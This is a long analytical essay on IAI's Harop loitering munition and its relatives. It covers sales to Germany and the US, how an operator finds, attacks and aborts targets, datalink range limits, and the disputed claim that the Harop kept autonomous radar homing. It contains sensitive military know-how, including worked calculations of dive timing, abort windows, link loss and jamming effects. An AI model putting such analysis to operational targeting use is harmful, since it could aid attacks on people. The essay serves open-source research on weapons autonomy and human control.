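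Estonia's defence ministry followed in 2023 with a large order for IAI loitering munitions. Defence Industry Europe's *MBDA Deutschland and IAI to jointly offer loitering munition to Bundeswehr* mentions the purchase but not the model, so the munitions may or may not have been Harops. The article is mainly about an agreement between IAI and MBDA's German company to make and market IAI's munitions in Germany. Globes' *Israeli firms to arm Germany with suicide drones* describes this as a partnership to sell the Harop, but the offer also included the Mini Harpy, the Rotem and the Harpy NG, an improved version of the radar-homing Harpy.

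The Harpy NG is an awkward product to offer Germany. In its 2024 reply, the German government defined a loitering munition as a guided missile that attacks after an operator has released it to attack. A Harpy attacks without an operator's release, so it would fall outside that definition. The government also rejected fully autonomous weapons and declared that every weapon in its forces was under human control. It cited the operator's continuous control as a reason Germany did not need another public debate like the one on armed drones. Germany, a prospective buyer, was explicitly demanding operator control, but the Harop had already offered this for at least fifteen years.

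Germany was considering IAI and two other Israeli manufacturers in 2023, but its 2026 orders have gone to other companies. Shephard Media's *Bundeswehr launches loitering munition spending spree with $2.16 billion unassigned* reports a €300 million contract for Rheinmetall's FV-014 and names munitions from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence, as the others in the programme. Much of the money was still unallocated, so MBDA and IAI could yet receive some of it.

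IAI's most recent attempt to enter a large market is in the United States. On 8 June 2026 Palladyne AI, a technology company in Salt Lake City, announced that it had obtained exclusive US rights to make and sell the Harpy, the Harop and the Mini Harpy. Palladyne will adapt the weapons to US requirements and manufacture components, while IAI supplies engineering help and key subsystems. The deal does not yet include a purchase by the US military.

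Palladyne first aimed to win a US Army competition for a long-range precision munition. Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026) quotes the notice in which the Army asked for a weapon that could reach more than 100 km and attack integrated air defences. The Army expected to award a prototype agreement worth $100–200 million in October 2026. Palladyne also wants to install its SwarmOS software, which would let the munitions share sensor data with one another and with other vehicles. In principle, a Harop's operator could then use a radar signal picked up by a Harpy to decide where to point the camera.

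### The Harpy beside the Harop

IAI kept improving the autonomous Harpy after it unveiled the operator-controlled Harop. In 2016, seven years after that unveiling, it brought out the Harpy NG, which has longer endurance and a receiver that covers more radar frequencies. Watts and Bode attribute the new version to the spread of more advanced air defences. Its release suggests that customers had not turned against weapons that pick their own targets.

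Palladyne AI, which sells both weapons, recommends the Harpy, with its anti-radiation seeker, for hunting radars that transmit intermittently. Its product table lists the Harop, with a camera and a "man in the loop", for combined reconnaissance and attack. This division makes military sense because many radar crews now transmit just long enough to locate an aircraft. A Harop's operator may be looking in the wrong place when they do, and approving the attack would use up some of the few seconds available.

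Palladyne is less careful about the distinction in its announcement, which describes both the Harpy and the Harop as "designed for autonomous operation, searching for and engaging hostile targets". Palladyne's own table contradicts this for the Harop's attack. The wording suggests that Palladyne expects American buyers to find autonomy attractive, or at least acceptable.

The Harpy's place in IAI's catalogue is weak evidence of demand, however, because it shares so much equipment with the Harop that it costs IAI little to keep offering it. No foreign buyer of the Harpy NG has been named, and Watts and Bode say only that the Israeli military may have it in service. Most of the large orders IAI has announced since 2009 were for the Harop.

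Those orders don't show whether buyers wanted the camera or the operator's control, because IAI sold the two together. The sales record would look the same whether a navy bought the Harop to hit ships or a government bought it to keep a person in charge. Separating these motives would require customers who chose between an operator-controlled weapon and an autonomous one with the same sensors. The Mini Harpy comes close, since IAI offers it with either arrangement, but its customers' choices are not public.

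In the American competition, the seller planned to offer autonomy before the buyer asked for it, the reverse of the usual account of export demand. Ben Wolff, Palladyne's chief executive, told Breaking Defense that the Army had not yet asked for radar homing, but that he intended to offer the Harpy's autonomous seeker anyway. "Maybe somebody will bite and maybe they won't," he said.

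## How a Harop operator finds, attacks and aborts

When IAI showed the Harop at Paris in June 2009, a unit consisted of launchers loaded with munitions and a mission control shelter, the cabin where an operator watches the video and orders attacks. ARMSNET's *Harop Israeli Loitering Munition Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, a page in an anonymous online database, lists twelve munitions per launcher and estimates a ground crew of three or four.

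### From the canister to the holding area

Before launch, each Harop sits in a sealed canister, and the crew programs it to fly to a "holding area", IAI's name for the region where it will circle. According to Airforce Technology, the launcher has its own fuelling system, so the crew can keep the weapon ready for long periods. At launch, a rocket booster pushes the Harop out of the canister, its wings unfold, and a small engine takes over, driving a tail propeller.

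The Harop flies to the holding area automatically, with periodic checks by the operator. Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, which quotes IAI officials, describes navigation that uses both internal and external systems. These are presumably onboard motion sensors and satellite signals, so jamming the satellite signals alone should not make the munition go off course.

An operator searches and attacks with one Harop at a time. If ten are in the air, the other nine are mostly a reserve, already close to the target area when the first one is gone.

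In 2015 IAI demonstrated the Harop in Israel for a foreign customer. IsraelDefense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* (2015) reports that the weapon loitered for several hours before anyone selected a target, then dived directly onto it.

### Searching through the camera

The seeker's thermal camera detects heat, so it works at night. The seeker can point anywhere in a hemisphere, which lets the operator keep watching one building while the Harop circles it.

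How much the operator can make out depends on how many pixels cover the object. The Johnson criteria, a rule of thumb US Army researchers developed in the 1950s, give rough pixel counts across the object's narrower side. Detecting that something is there takes about two pixels, recognising it as a truck rather than a tank takes about eight, and identifying the type of truck takes about thirteen. At each of these counts, a trained observer succeeds only about half the time.

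Suppose the picture is 640 pixels wide and the target is a truck 2.5 m wide, seen from directly above. The operator can detect the truck with 800 m of ground in view, but has to zoom in to 200 m to recognise it and to about 120 m to identify it. At five seconds per view, searching 100 square kilometres takes 13 minutes with the 800 m view and nearly three and a half hours with the 200 m view. An operator would therefore do best to scan with a wide view and zoom in on anything suspicious, at the risk of missing a truck that appears only two pixels wide.

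A person half a metre across covers fewer than two pixels when the operator has zoomed in just far enough to recognise a truck. The operator could then identify the truck correctly and still miss someone standing beside it.

IAI's Harop brochure does not describe the camera's zoom. ARMSNET names the camera as the "POF-200", probably an error for the POP200, a stabilised camera turret from IAI's Tamam division. SIBAT's *ISRAEL at Aero India 2017* (2017), a catalogue from the Israeli defence ministry's export office, describes a smaller turret of the same family whose daylight camera has continuous zoom. If the Harop's camera is similar, the operator can move smoothly between the wide and narrow views, but ARMSNET is weak evidence for which camera the Harop carries.

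### Selecting a target and diving on it

In IAI's older description of the Harop, which Watts and Bode quote, the operator uses the video "to select a target, and to attack it". Selecting a target tells the computer which part of the picture to follow, and the order to attack starts the dive. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the operator must attack immediately after selecting a target. An operator who has found a launcher in a village could presumably watch it until it drives out into open country.

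The computer tracks the chosen spot. A typical video tracker stores the pattern there, looks for the same pattern in the next frame and moves the camera to keep it centred. During the dive, the aircraft also steers towards that spot. Without a tracker, the operator would have to steer a fast aircraft by hand, using video that arrives slightly late. IAI says in the SIBAT catalogue that the automatic tracker in one of its other cameras reduces the operator's workload.

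A tracker follows a pattern, so it may lose the target or pick up the wrong one if the truck passes behind a building or a similar truck drives in front of it. The operator therefore still has a job after ordering the attack. Defense Update says the operator monitors the dive until the Harop hits the target.

The Harop can attack from any direction and at any angle from flat to vertical. A steep dive gives the highest speed and the most destructive effect, according to Defense Update. It also helps because most air defence systems cannot detect or engage a target directly overhead, according to The Aviationist's description of the Harpy. A shallow approach suits a target with an opening in its side, such as a shelter with its doors open. The 2009 accounts do not specify who chooses the angle, but IAI's current brochure lists planning the attack route among the Harop's functions. The computer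 may therefore work out the approach even when a person has picked the target.

The attacking Harop's video ends at impact, so the operator can send a second Harop to film the result. At 100 knots (185 km/h), one circling 5 km away would arrive in about a minute and a half, and it could attack the target again if the first strike had failed. Its camera can show whether a radar has been destroyed or its crew has only switched it off. A weapon with only a radar receiver can't distinguish the two, because the radar is silent in both cases.

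### Calling off the attack

The operator can abort the attack during the dive, for example if a bus pulls up next to the target. The Harop then returns to loitering, and the operator can attack the same target later or choose a different one. The law of war sometimes requires an attacker to abort. The Aviationist considers the ability to abort most useful in urban warfare and counter-terrorism, where bystanders are likely to be close.

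An IAI source told Vayu Aerospace that the operator can abort "seconds before striking". Boulanin and Verbruggen similarly put the limit for loitering munitions under operator control at a few seconds before impact. Neither gives an exact number of seconds.

Several sources give a top speed of 225 knots, or 417 km/h, though The Aviationist gives it for the Harpy. At that speed, the Harop covers 116 m every second, so a vertical dive from 2 km would take about 17 seconds. A real dive would take somewhat longer, because the Harop enters it at a lower speed. If it starts at 100 knots and accelerates steadily to 225 knots at the bottom, the dive takes about 24 seconds.

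The operator can use only some of those seconds to decide, because an aircraft in a vertical dive needs room to pull out. The radius of its turn is its speed squared divided by its sideways acceleration. Assuming the Harop can manage three times the acceleration of gravity, the radius at top speed is 116² ÷ 29.4, or about 460 m. It must begin to pull out at least 460 m above the ground, four seconds before it would have hit. If the operator takes two seconds to notice a problem and react, and the video and the command take another second to transmit, an event in the last seven seconds comes too late for the operator to abort. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 100 m in that time.

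A shallower dive gives the operator more time to abort. At 30 degrees to the horizontal and the same top speed, the dive from 2 km lasts about 35 seconds. The Harop also doesn't have to turn as far, so by the same assumptions it could pull out as late as about one second before impact. An operator worried about bystanders might therefore prefer a shallow approach where no buildings stand in the way.

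The picture gets sharper as the Harop approaches, but perhaps too late for the operator to abort. Suppose the view is 200 m wide when the dive begins at 2 km, and the operator doesn't change the zoom. Eight pixels will cover a person only when the Harop is 400 m away, which is too close to pull out of a vertical dive. The operator can avoid this by zooming in earlier, but then loses sight of the surrounding streets, from which a person might walk into the target area.

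When it is too late to pull out, the operator may still be able to steer the Harop aside. Under the same assumptions, it needs about two seconds to shift its point of impact by 50 m. It would still crash, and its warhead could explode, so this is useful only if there is empty ground nearby. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention that operators can order some loitering munitions to destroy themselves, but don't specify which ones.

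A Harop cannot land, so aborting an attack does not save the munition for another day. An operator who aborts early in the flight can search for hours more, but one who aborts with twenty minutes of fuel left will probably lose the weapon without hitting anything. The published accounts don't discuss whether this affects operators' decisions, but it gives operators a reason to accept a doubtful target late in a flight that they would have refused earlier.

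### How far the link reaches

The operator can abort only if the command reaches the munition. For a direct datalink, the limit is the radio horizon, as it was for Cutlass. The maximum distance over flat ground is approximately

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. The factor 4.12 comes from the earth's radius, which engineers increase by a third in this calculation because the air bends radio waves slightly downwards.

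If a control station has a 10 m mast and the munition is 150 km away, the munition has to be at least about 1,100 m up to stay in sight of the mast. Dividing 150 by 4.12 gives 36.4, subtracting √10, or 3.2, leaves 33.2, and squaring that gives about 1,100. The table repeats the calculation for other distances and adds how long before impact a Harop in a vertical dive would drop out of sight of the mast. These figures are illustrative and assume a constant speed of 417 km/h.

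| Distance from the mast | Lowest height with line of sight | Time before impact when the link drops |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 80 m | under 1 second |
| 100 km | 450 m | 4 seconds |
| 150 km | 1,100 m | 10 seconds |
| 200 km | 2,060 m | 18 seconds |

When the Harop is 50 km from the ground antenna, the operator keeps control almost until impact. At 150 km, the operator loses the picture ten seconds before impact, while the Harop could still pull out of its dive. At 200 km, a dive from an altitude of 2 km would begin out of contact. A shallower dive lengthens the time without a link because the Harop spends longer at low altitude. At 150 km, a 30-degree dive increases that time from ten seconds to nineteen. IAI advertises both a reach of 200 km and the ability to abort seconds before impact, but a short antenna mast on flat ground cannot provide both at once.

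Raising the antenna solves much of the problem. Placing the same mast on a 500 m hill lowers the minimum height at 200 km from 2,060 m to about 670 m. A relay aircraft is better still. At 15,000 ft (4,572 m), the ceiling ARMSNET gives for the Harop, it has a line of sight to the ground up to about 280 km away. IAI and Raytheon planned relays for Cutlass, and the German trials used one. The Aviationist suggests that land-based Harops also rely on some kind of relay, since it mentions the lack of relays at sea as a difficulty for the naval version. IAI (2017) confirms that it adjusted the communication channel for ships but doesn't explain how.

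Low cloud can shorten the link's range by forcing the Harop to fly lower. If the clouds begin at 600 m, the operator has to bring the Harop below them to see anything through the camera. At that height, a 10 m mast can reach the Harop only up to about 114 km away.

The line-of-sight formula also shows that nobody could control a Harop directly at 1,000 km, a range that several sources give. It would have to fly 57 km up, more than twelve times its reported ceiling, to stay in view of a 10 m mast. At its ceiling, the direct link reaches about 290 km. Other Harops could relay the signal farther. Two relays would be enough if all three aircraft flew at 15,000 ft, but neither relay would return, so the user would lose three Harops in one attack at 1,000 km.

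Perry (2009), in a note on StrategyPage, reports that each Harop has a built-in relay, which extends operator control beyond 150 km. But the speed, control distance and relays that Perry describes all match what Defense Update had published about Cutlass a few months earlier. Perry may have applied the Cutlass figures to the Harop, so this is weak evidence that the Harop has relays.

A satellite link would work beyond the radio horizon. Flight International reported one while the Harop was in development, and Airforce Technology also describes video arriving by satellite. Al Jundi, an Emirati military magazine, has a garbled version in which the camera itself communicates with satellites. Autonomy Global's *IAI’s Advanced HAROP Loitering Munition Gets Stealth Upgrade and Naval Integration* says, without giving a source, that the newest Harop has "enhanced satellite connectivity". IAI's current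 brochure and product page do not mention a satellite link, but the company's *Communications Suite for Loitering Munitions* (2025) offers satellite terminals weighing 1.6 to 4.5 kg, alongside lighter sets for direct radio and private 5G networks. It does not name the Harop, though the Harop, at about 135 kg, could carry one of these terminals.

A satellite link adds delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, 36,000 km above the equator, and back down. The video has to make that trip before the operator can react, and the command then has to make it too, which adds up to about half a second, not including the time needed to compress and display the video. IAI advertises "low latency" for its communications suite but gives no figure.

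### What happens when the link breaks

IAI's Harop brochure and product page omit the video's resolution and delay, and what a Harop does when it loses contact. The last omission is the most important. If contact is lost before the operator has ordered an attack, the Harop can safely keep circling or climb until the signal returns. During the dive, however, the on-board tracker can finish the attack without the operator, so the designers had to decide whether it should.

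If the Harop continues its dive after losing the link, the operator can no longer abort the attack. If it breaks off, an enemy can protect a target by jamming the link, and long-range attacks become nearly impossible without a relay or satellite, because every dive ends below the horizon of a distant mast. At 150 km, a Harop with only a direct link would abort every vertical attack at a height of 1,100 m. IAI must therefore either let the dive continue without contact or depend on a relay or satellite for distant targets. It could also let the customer choose before launch.

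IAI promises in its brochure that the Harop "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". Immunity to jamming of GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, such as GPS) helps the Harop determine its position, but does not protect the separate link that carries video and commands. The description of the communications suite mentions encryption and a reduced chance of disruption, which would be relevant, but again does not name the Harop.

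### Six hours or nine, 200 km or 1,000 km

Published specifications of the Harop disagree with one another, sometimes by a factor of five. Most of the differences have a simple explanation.

The Harop's endurance has increased. Accounts from 2009 and IsraelDefense's report on the 2015 demonstrations give six hours, while The Aviationist in 2022 and IAI's current brochure give nine. Vayu Aerospace attributes the longer flight time to a series of upgrades and mentions improved engines and aerodynamics. IAI probably made this change between 2015 and 2022, and pages that still list six hours describe an older Harop.

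The 1,000 km in the early accounts is how far the aircraft can fly in one direction, which would take most of its six hours at 100 knots, as with Cutlass. The 200 km figure is the distance over which an operator can control it. ARMSNET lists them separately as "range" and "communication range", and The Aviationist ties the 200 km to the datalink. Vayu Aerospace writes that upgrades extended the "flight ranges" to 200 km, but the writer probably meant the control distance, which may have been 150 km at first, because the aircraft could already fly 1,000 km.

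The 200 km figure matters more to a user, because a Harop beyond the range of its link cannot send pictures or receive an order to attack. Flying that far at 100 knots takes about 65 minutes, which leaves nearly five hours to search with the older version and nearly eight with the newer one.

| Property | Published figures | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Endurance | 6 or 9 hours | Earlier and upgraded versions |
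| Range | 150, 200 or 1,000 km | Control distance for the first two, flying distance for the last |
| Speed | 185 or 417 km/h | Cruising speed and top speed |
| Warhead | 15, 16 or 23 kg | Unclear; ARMSNET gives 23 kg for the whole payload |
| Accuracy | Within 1 m or within 5 m | Unclear; The Aviationist gives the first, Al Jundi the second |
| Wingspan | 3 m | Sources agree |
| Weight | 135 kg | Watts and Bode give this for the Harop, Flight International for the Harpy |

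The warhead weight is the most puzzling figure. The 2009 reports give 23 kg, but IsraelDefense gives 15 kg in 2015. The endurance was still six hours then, so IAI does not seem to have reduced the explosive to carry fuel for the extra three hours. The one-metre accuracy figure is a "circular error probable", meaning that half of all hits should fall within one metre of the aiming point.

### Approval or veto

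IAI's October 2025 brochure describes the Harop as "supervised by remote human-in-the-loop mission control". Read literally, this combines two different arrangements, since "in-the-loop" means that the operator must approve the attack, while "supervised" suggests that the operator can only veto it.

Boulanin and Verbruggen mix the terms in a similar way. For air defence systems, they use "in the loop" to mean that a human must give approval, but they describe the "human-in-the-loop mode" of loitering munitions as one in which an operator "supervises the system" and can abort the attack. The word "supervised" in IAI's brochure is therefore not enough to show that the Harop attacks without an order.

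In earlier descriptions, the operator clearly approves the attack. IAI's older text says that the operator selects the target and attacks it. Vayu Aerospace reports that the operator decides "when to attack and when to abort", while the Harop runs automatic processes. When IAI unveiled the naval version in 2017, Boaz Levi, then head of its missile division, said it let the operator choose "the precise timing of the attack". Airforce Technology writes that the operator can approve or abort engagements. These accounts are consistent, but they all seem to go back to IAI, so they amount to one source.

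The design could have changed since then, but the wording of IAI's current product page is poor evidence that it has. The page lists "detection, recognition, acquisition and attack" among the Harop's abilities and does not mention an operator. IAI was already using such language in 2017, when the line "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets" appeared in the SIBAT catalogue directly above an entry for "man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage". The 2025 brochure repeats the man-in-the-loop entry word for word. If IAI has added recognition software, a newer Harop might find targets for the operator to approve, or even attack them unless the operator objects.

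In the detailed accounts, the Harop keeps circling until the operator orders an attack, as it did for hours in the 2015 demonstrations. It then dives and hits the target unless the operator intervenes. The operator therefore has to approve the attack before the dive and can veto it during the dive. IAI's sentence can be read as describing the veto with a label that belongs to the approval. This is the most likely reading, though IAI has not published a plain statement that the Harop never attacks without an order.

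Azerbaijan reportedly used the operator-controlled mode in April 2016. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its Harops hit six Armenian military targets in Nagorno-Karabakh that month, including a bus full of volunteers. *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (Peck, 2016) describes a video that appears to show a Harop diving behind a hill before an explosion. But Azerbaijan denied using the weapon in combat, according to C4ISRNET's *Azerbaijan shows off kamikaze drone in military exercises* (2018).

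## 2009 to 2025: whether the Harop kept the Harpy's radar homing

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop's "human-in-the-loop mode", which implies that it has another. In their account, the other mode is the Harpy's, in which the weapon searches for radar signals and attacks a match without anyone's approval. A Harop could do this only if it had an anti-radiation seeker as well as its camera. Several accounts since 2009 describe such a dual seeker, but IAI's own descriptions mention only the camera.

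If the Harop kept the Harpy's radar homing, IAI added an operator without removing any of the Harpy's autonomy; otherwise, the operator replaced the autonomous attack.

### Where the two-mode account comes from

The claim that the Harop kept the Harpy's radar homing dates from early 2009, when IAI was preparing to show the Harop in India. An unsigned text on the blog The Asian Defence (2009) appears to be a copy of a post by the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman for *Aviation Week*. It describes a talk by Yair Ramati, IAI's marketing vice-president, at a seminar before the Aero India show. An image of the Harop was "tucked into a corner" of Ramati's presentation. The post states that the weapon has a camera "in addition to its anti-radar homing system", but doesn't attribute this to Ramati or anyone else. The image probably couldn't show whether the aircraft had a radio receiver inside.

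Defense Update also says that the Harop "augments the Harpy's RF [radio frequency] seeker with an electro-optical sensor", but the two texts are too similar to count separately. Both list the outer wing extensions, the longer nose and the canard foreplane (a small wing near the front) in that order, then mention the "vehicle-mounted container", and then moving targets and shut-down radars. Either one writer used the other's text or both worked from the same material. Defense Update adds a good deal about Cutlass and the British competition, but nothing more about the seeker.

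Perry (2009), writing on StrategyPage that July, describes "two modes of guidance", one that homes on radio emissions and one in which the operator picks a target through the camera. Perry also lists the same three airframe features. The phrase "anti-radar homing system" matches the blog post, and the control range and relays match what Defense Update had written about Cutlass, so Perry probably combined the two earlier texts.

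Airforce Technology also describes two guidance modes, but with the kind of mistakes that come from rewording someone else's text. It says silent targets are detected by "the electro-optical sensor of the RF seeker", which merges two different instruments into one. Defense Update had described a munition that spots targets exposed before their activation and attacks them immediately, but in Airforce Technology's version, the Harop strikes a target "immediately before its activation".

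DIMSE, an online database of Israeli arms exports, says without citing a source that the Harop can operate "fully autonomously" or under manual control. It also says a Harop can fly home and land if it finds no target, which is wrong because the Harop cannot land.

All of these accounts could come from one or two texts from early 2009, neither of which explains how its writer knew about the seeker.

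### SIPRI's list of four

The two-mode account is authoritative largely because the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published Boulanin and Verbruggen's study. They found that most loitering munitions were remotely controlled, and identified only four operational types that could find, track and attack targets fully autonomously: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, a smaller Israeli munition. They wrote that all except the original Harpy had both a human-in-the-loop mode and a fully autonomous one.

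For the statement about two modes, the study cites a 2016 IsraelDefense article, a Defense Update page about the Harpy and a page about the Harop on GlobalSecurity, a reference website. For the list of four, it cites a 2015 chapter by Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst. None of these is an IAI document, though IsraelDefense may well have got its information from the company. The citations could include an independent source, but the study does not specify which of them supports the claim about the Harop.

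The same sentence may be wrong about the Harpy NG. IAI calls it an autonomous anti-radiation munition, and the Israeli news site Ynetnews, in its report on the launch, describes only preprogrammed, fire-and-forget attacks. If Boulanin and Verbruggen were wrong that the Harpy NG has an operator-controlled mode, they could also have been wrong that the Harop has an autonomous one.

Their claim is also narrower than the phrase "complete autonomy" suggests. They write that the autonomous mode "seems to be reserved only for SEAD missions" and that the weapon then behaves much like an anti-radiation missile. They believe users prefer to have an operator for armoured vehicles and other valuable targets. So even if they are right, a Harop operating autonomously would attack radars. Their study provides no evidence that it can pick out a tank or a group of soldiers in a camera image without an operator.

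Watts and Bode's 2023 catalogue contains both accounts of whether the Harop kept the Harpy's radar homing. They place the Harop among "anti-radiation systems", yet the only sensors they list for it are electro-optical and infrared cameras, whereas they list a radio-frequency seeker for the Harpy. In the entry on autonomous attack, they quote analysts who describe the Harop as a weapon that "autonomously homes in on radar emitters", which it could not do with the sensors listed two pages earlier. They don't resolve the contradiction, though they warn at the start that open sources on autonomy can be vague and contradictory. The radar-homing description comes from the analysts, and the sensor list comes from The Aviationist and a US Army equipment database.

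### IAI's descriptions

The camera-only account predates the Indian show. In 2008, Flight International described a Harop with a camera that the operator would use to select targets, and did not mention a radar seeker. The Harpy was still on offer as the "baseline" system.

IAI's June 2009 announcement of its $100 million contract matches this. BDS Movement's *IAI to Supply HAROP System for Over $100 Million*, a copy of the announcement on the website of a campaign to boycott Israel, describes the seeker as a thermal imager and a colour daylight camera. Globes' *IAI wins major foreign munitions deal* (2009) carries the same text, dated 16 June, which also describes "Man in the Loop operation". A day later, AIN's *HAROP loiters with intent* (2009) reported from the Paris Air Show that the weapon found targets with a camera turret in its nose and that an operator could be in the loop "throughout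 its mission".

IAI has kept to this description. In its 2017 announcement of the naval Harop, IAI repeated the 2009 wording about the cameras almost exactly. It called the Harpy and Harpy NG autonomous anti-radiation weapons and the Harop an "(EO/IR)-guided, man-in-the-loop" one. In the October 2025 brochure, IAI lists only an EO/IR seeker for the Harop.

These omissions would be weak evidence by themselves, because a company can leave a feature out of a brochure. More directly, an IAI source told Vayu Aerospace that the big difference between the weapons was "the replacement of Harpy's radiation seeker with the Harop's electro-optical seeker". The interview is undated but mentions a miniature Harpy, so it probably took place in 2019 or later. The Aviationist, which had IAI's help, likewise writes that the Harop "swapped" the radiation seeker for the electro-optical one.

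These accounts aren't independent either, since nearly all of them trace back to IAI. But IAI built the weapon and knows which seeker it carries. It also has little commercial reason to hide an autonomous mode. IAI advertises the Harpy as "Fully Autonomous", and a Harop that could also hunt radars by itself would be easier to sell to an air force. Military secrecy is a more plausible motive, since a customer might have asked IAI not to reveal a capability. But that would not explain why an IAI official volunteered that the seeker had been replaced, unless the official was deliberately misleading the magazine.

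IAI says in its 2025 brochure that the Mini Harpy is the only loitering munition with a dual seeker, which is further evidence that the Harop did not keep the Harpy's radar homing. The claim is doubtful worldwide, because Watts and Bode list both kinds of sensor for the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese munition that closely resembles the Harpy, although they take each sensor from a different source. IAI could have overlooked or ignored a Taiwanese competitor, but it is much less likely to have forgotten the Harop, which it names in the same brochure as one of the two weapons whose advantages the Mini Harpy combines.

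### Could both accounts be right?

IAI might have planned a dual seeker and dropped it. Around 2000, it proposed a Harpy with a datalink, a radar receiver and a camera. A journalist who remembered that plan could have assumed in 2009 that the new weapon was the result. If IAI did drop the dual seeker, it must have done so early, because the 2008 description mentions only the camera. No published account records such a decision or a reason for it. This explanation is the most plausible way to reconcile the sources, but it rests on a resemblance between two designs.

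Interchangeable seekers are another possibility. There is no account of crews exchanging them in the field. If IAI exchanged them at the factory, the result would be a Harop airframe with a radar receiver, which is more or less what it later sold as the Harpy NG. The Harpy and the Harop also share launch canisters and a control shelter, so a customer could use both from the same battery. Someone describing that battery could truthfully say that it attacks radars autonomously and other targets under an operator's control, though no single munition does both.

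Some customers could also have received a special version with radar homing. This is hardest to rule out for Israel's own forces, which publish little about their weapons. Germany paid for changes, but the known ones were to the ground stations and the relay. Turkey already had Harpys, so it had less need for a Harop that also homed in on radar.

The names have probably helped the claim persist. Defense Update and Airforce Technology both call the Harop "Harpy 2", which suggests an enhanced Harpy, but Watts and Bode trace the nickname to the shared canisters and control stations. The Harpy NG made confusion even easier because it has the same outline as the Harop when seen from above. It appeared in 2016, too late to have misled anyone in 2009, but a year before SIPRI's study described both weapons in one sentence.

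The production Harop probably has only a camera, so SIPRI's list of weapons capable of fully autonomous attack should probably not include it. The claim that the Harop kept the Harpy's radar homing has been repeated, but it needs better evidence, such as a customer's technical manual or photographs of a radar receiver in a recovered Harop.

### The Harpy NG

IAI unveiled the Harpy NG at the Singapore air show in February 2016, after more than two years of development. Ynetnews reported that its receiver could detect radars at lower frequencies than before, and published specifications list the lower limit as 0.8 GHz, down from 2 GHz. Many long-range search radars transmit between 1 and 2 GHz, while the radars that guide missiles mostly use higher frequencies. The older Harpy could therefore attack a missile battery's guidance radar but would have missed many of the search radars that warned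 the battery of approaching aircraft.

According to Ynetnews, the Harpy NG could fly for about nine hours, 40 per cent longer than its predecessor, and carried 15 kg of explosive. The current Harop has the same endurance and carries the same weight of explosive. Together with the shared planform, this suggests that IAI took the Harop's airframe and replaced the camera with a radar receiver. The reported weights don't quite fit, at 160 kg for the Harpy NG and 135 kg for the Harop, possibly because only one figure includes the rocket booster.

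The Harpy NG also makes more choices in flight than a weapon that attacks the first matching signal. The crew can load several attack scenarios before launch. If the munition doesn't find its primary target, it goes on to a secondary one or crashes in an area the crew has chosen. For example, a crew could program it to search first for the guidance radar of a particular missile battery and to attack a search radar only if the guidance radar isn't transmitting. The crew sets all the priorities beforehand, and nobody reviews them when the munition acts on them.

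If the Harop had already been able to home on radars, IAI would have had less reason to spend two years on this weapon. This isn't conclusive, because a buyer might still have wanted a weapon with a better receiver and without the expense of a camera and datalink.

### The Mini Harpy and the cued camera

Three years later, IAI put both seekers in one munition, the Mini Harpy, which it announced as combining the capabilities of the Harop and the Harpy (IAI, 2019). Lappin's report for the defence publisher Janes, *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, says it can lock on to radars and also has "man-in-the-loop electro-optical guidance". Boaz Levy, the head of IAI's missile division, called the combination "unique", which suggests that the Harop IAI had been selling for ten years did not have both seekers.

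The Mini Harpy is much smaller than the Harop. At its launch it weighed 45 kg, carried a charge of about 8 kg and could fly for two hours at ranges of up to 100 km. IAI's 2025 brochure lists a weight of 50 kg, a charge of 7 kg and a flight time of one hour, while its product page lists a flight time of at least 80 minutes. A user would need several in succession to cover an area for as long as one Harop can. IAI nevertheless had more than one launch customer by February 2019, according to Shephard's *Aero India 2019* (2019).

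Levy said the weapon was meant for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. Neither a radar seeker nor a camera handles these well alone, since a Harpy breaks off its attack when the signal stops and a Harop's operator may be looking elsewhere when it starts.

Watts and Bode describe how, in a munition with both a radar receiver and a camera, a detection by the receiver can "cue" the camera so that the operator can inspect the target and approve the attack. The receiver measures the direction of the signal, and the camera turns that way. The operator then searches a small area for the radar and checks what is around it before deciding whether to attack. If the operator approves, the munition can follow the target's image and no longer needs the signal.

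A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the munition is 2 km up and 10 km from the radar along the ground, and the receiver's direction is accurate to within 2 degrees both sideways and up and down. The sideways error leaves a strip 700 m wide. The vertical error makes the strip about 3.7 km long, because the munition is looking along the ground at a shallow angle. The radar is then within an area of about 2.6 square kilometres. With a camera view 200 m across and five seconds for each view, an operator could search that area in about six minutes, compared with nearly three and a half hours for 100 square kilometres.

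If the radar is still transmitting when the munition is 3 km away, the strip shrinks to about 210 m by 450 m, which the operator can search in a few views. But a radar that blinks will usually have stopped transmitting by then, because the munition takes over a minute to cover the 7 km between those two points, even at the 200 knots (370 km/h) IAI gives as the Mini Harpy's speed. The operator would have to rely on the first, less precise direction and hope to finish the search before the radar's crew packs up and leaves.

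The operator's approval adds little to this delay and has some military value. An enemy can set up a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar, and a weapon that only compares signals may dive on it. An operator may notice that the target is a box on a trailer, or that a real radar is parked beside a clinic.

### When nobody has to approve

The Mini Harpy's operator can use the camera to check a radar detection before approving an attack, but this check is optional. The Aviationist describes the weapon as attacking "fully autonomously" when it uses the radar seeker against transmitting targets, and under an operator's control when it uses the camera against silent ones. The operator can abort in both cases, so in the autonomous mode the operator is on the loop as long as the datalink works. An operator who uses the camera check before approving an attack is in the loop for a transmitting target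 too.

Weather could determine whether a crew uses the camera or the radar seeker. IAI advertises "mission execution under adverse weather conditions", which fits a radio receiver better than a camera, because thick cloud blocks a camera's view. If the munition is above the clouds, the crew could bring it down to look, abandon the attack or let the radar seeker carry it out. If the rules require a person to see the target first, the radar seeker loses much of its advantage in bad weather.

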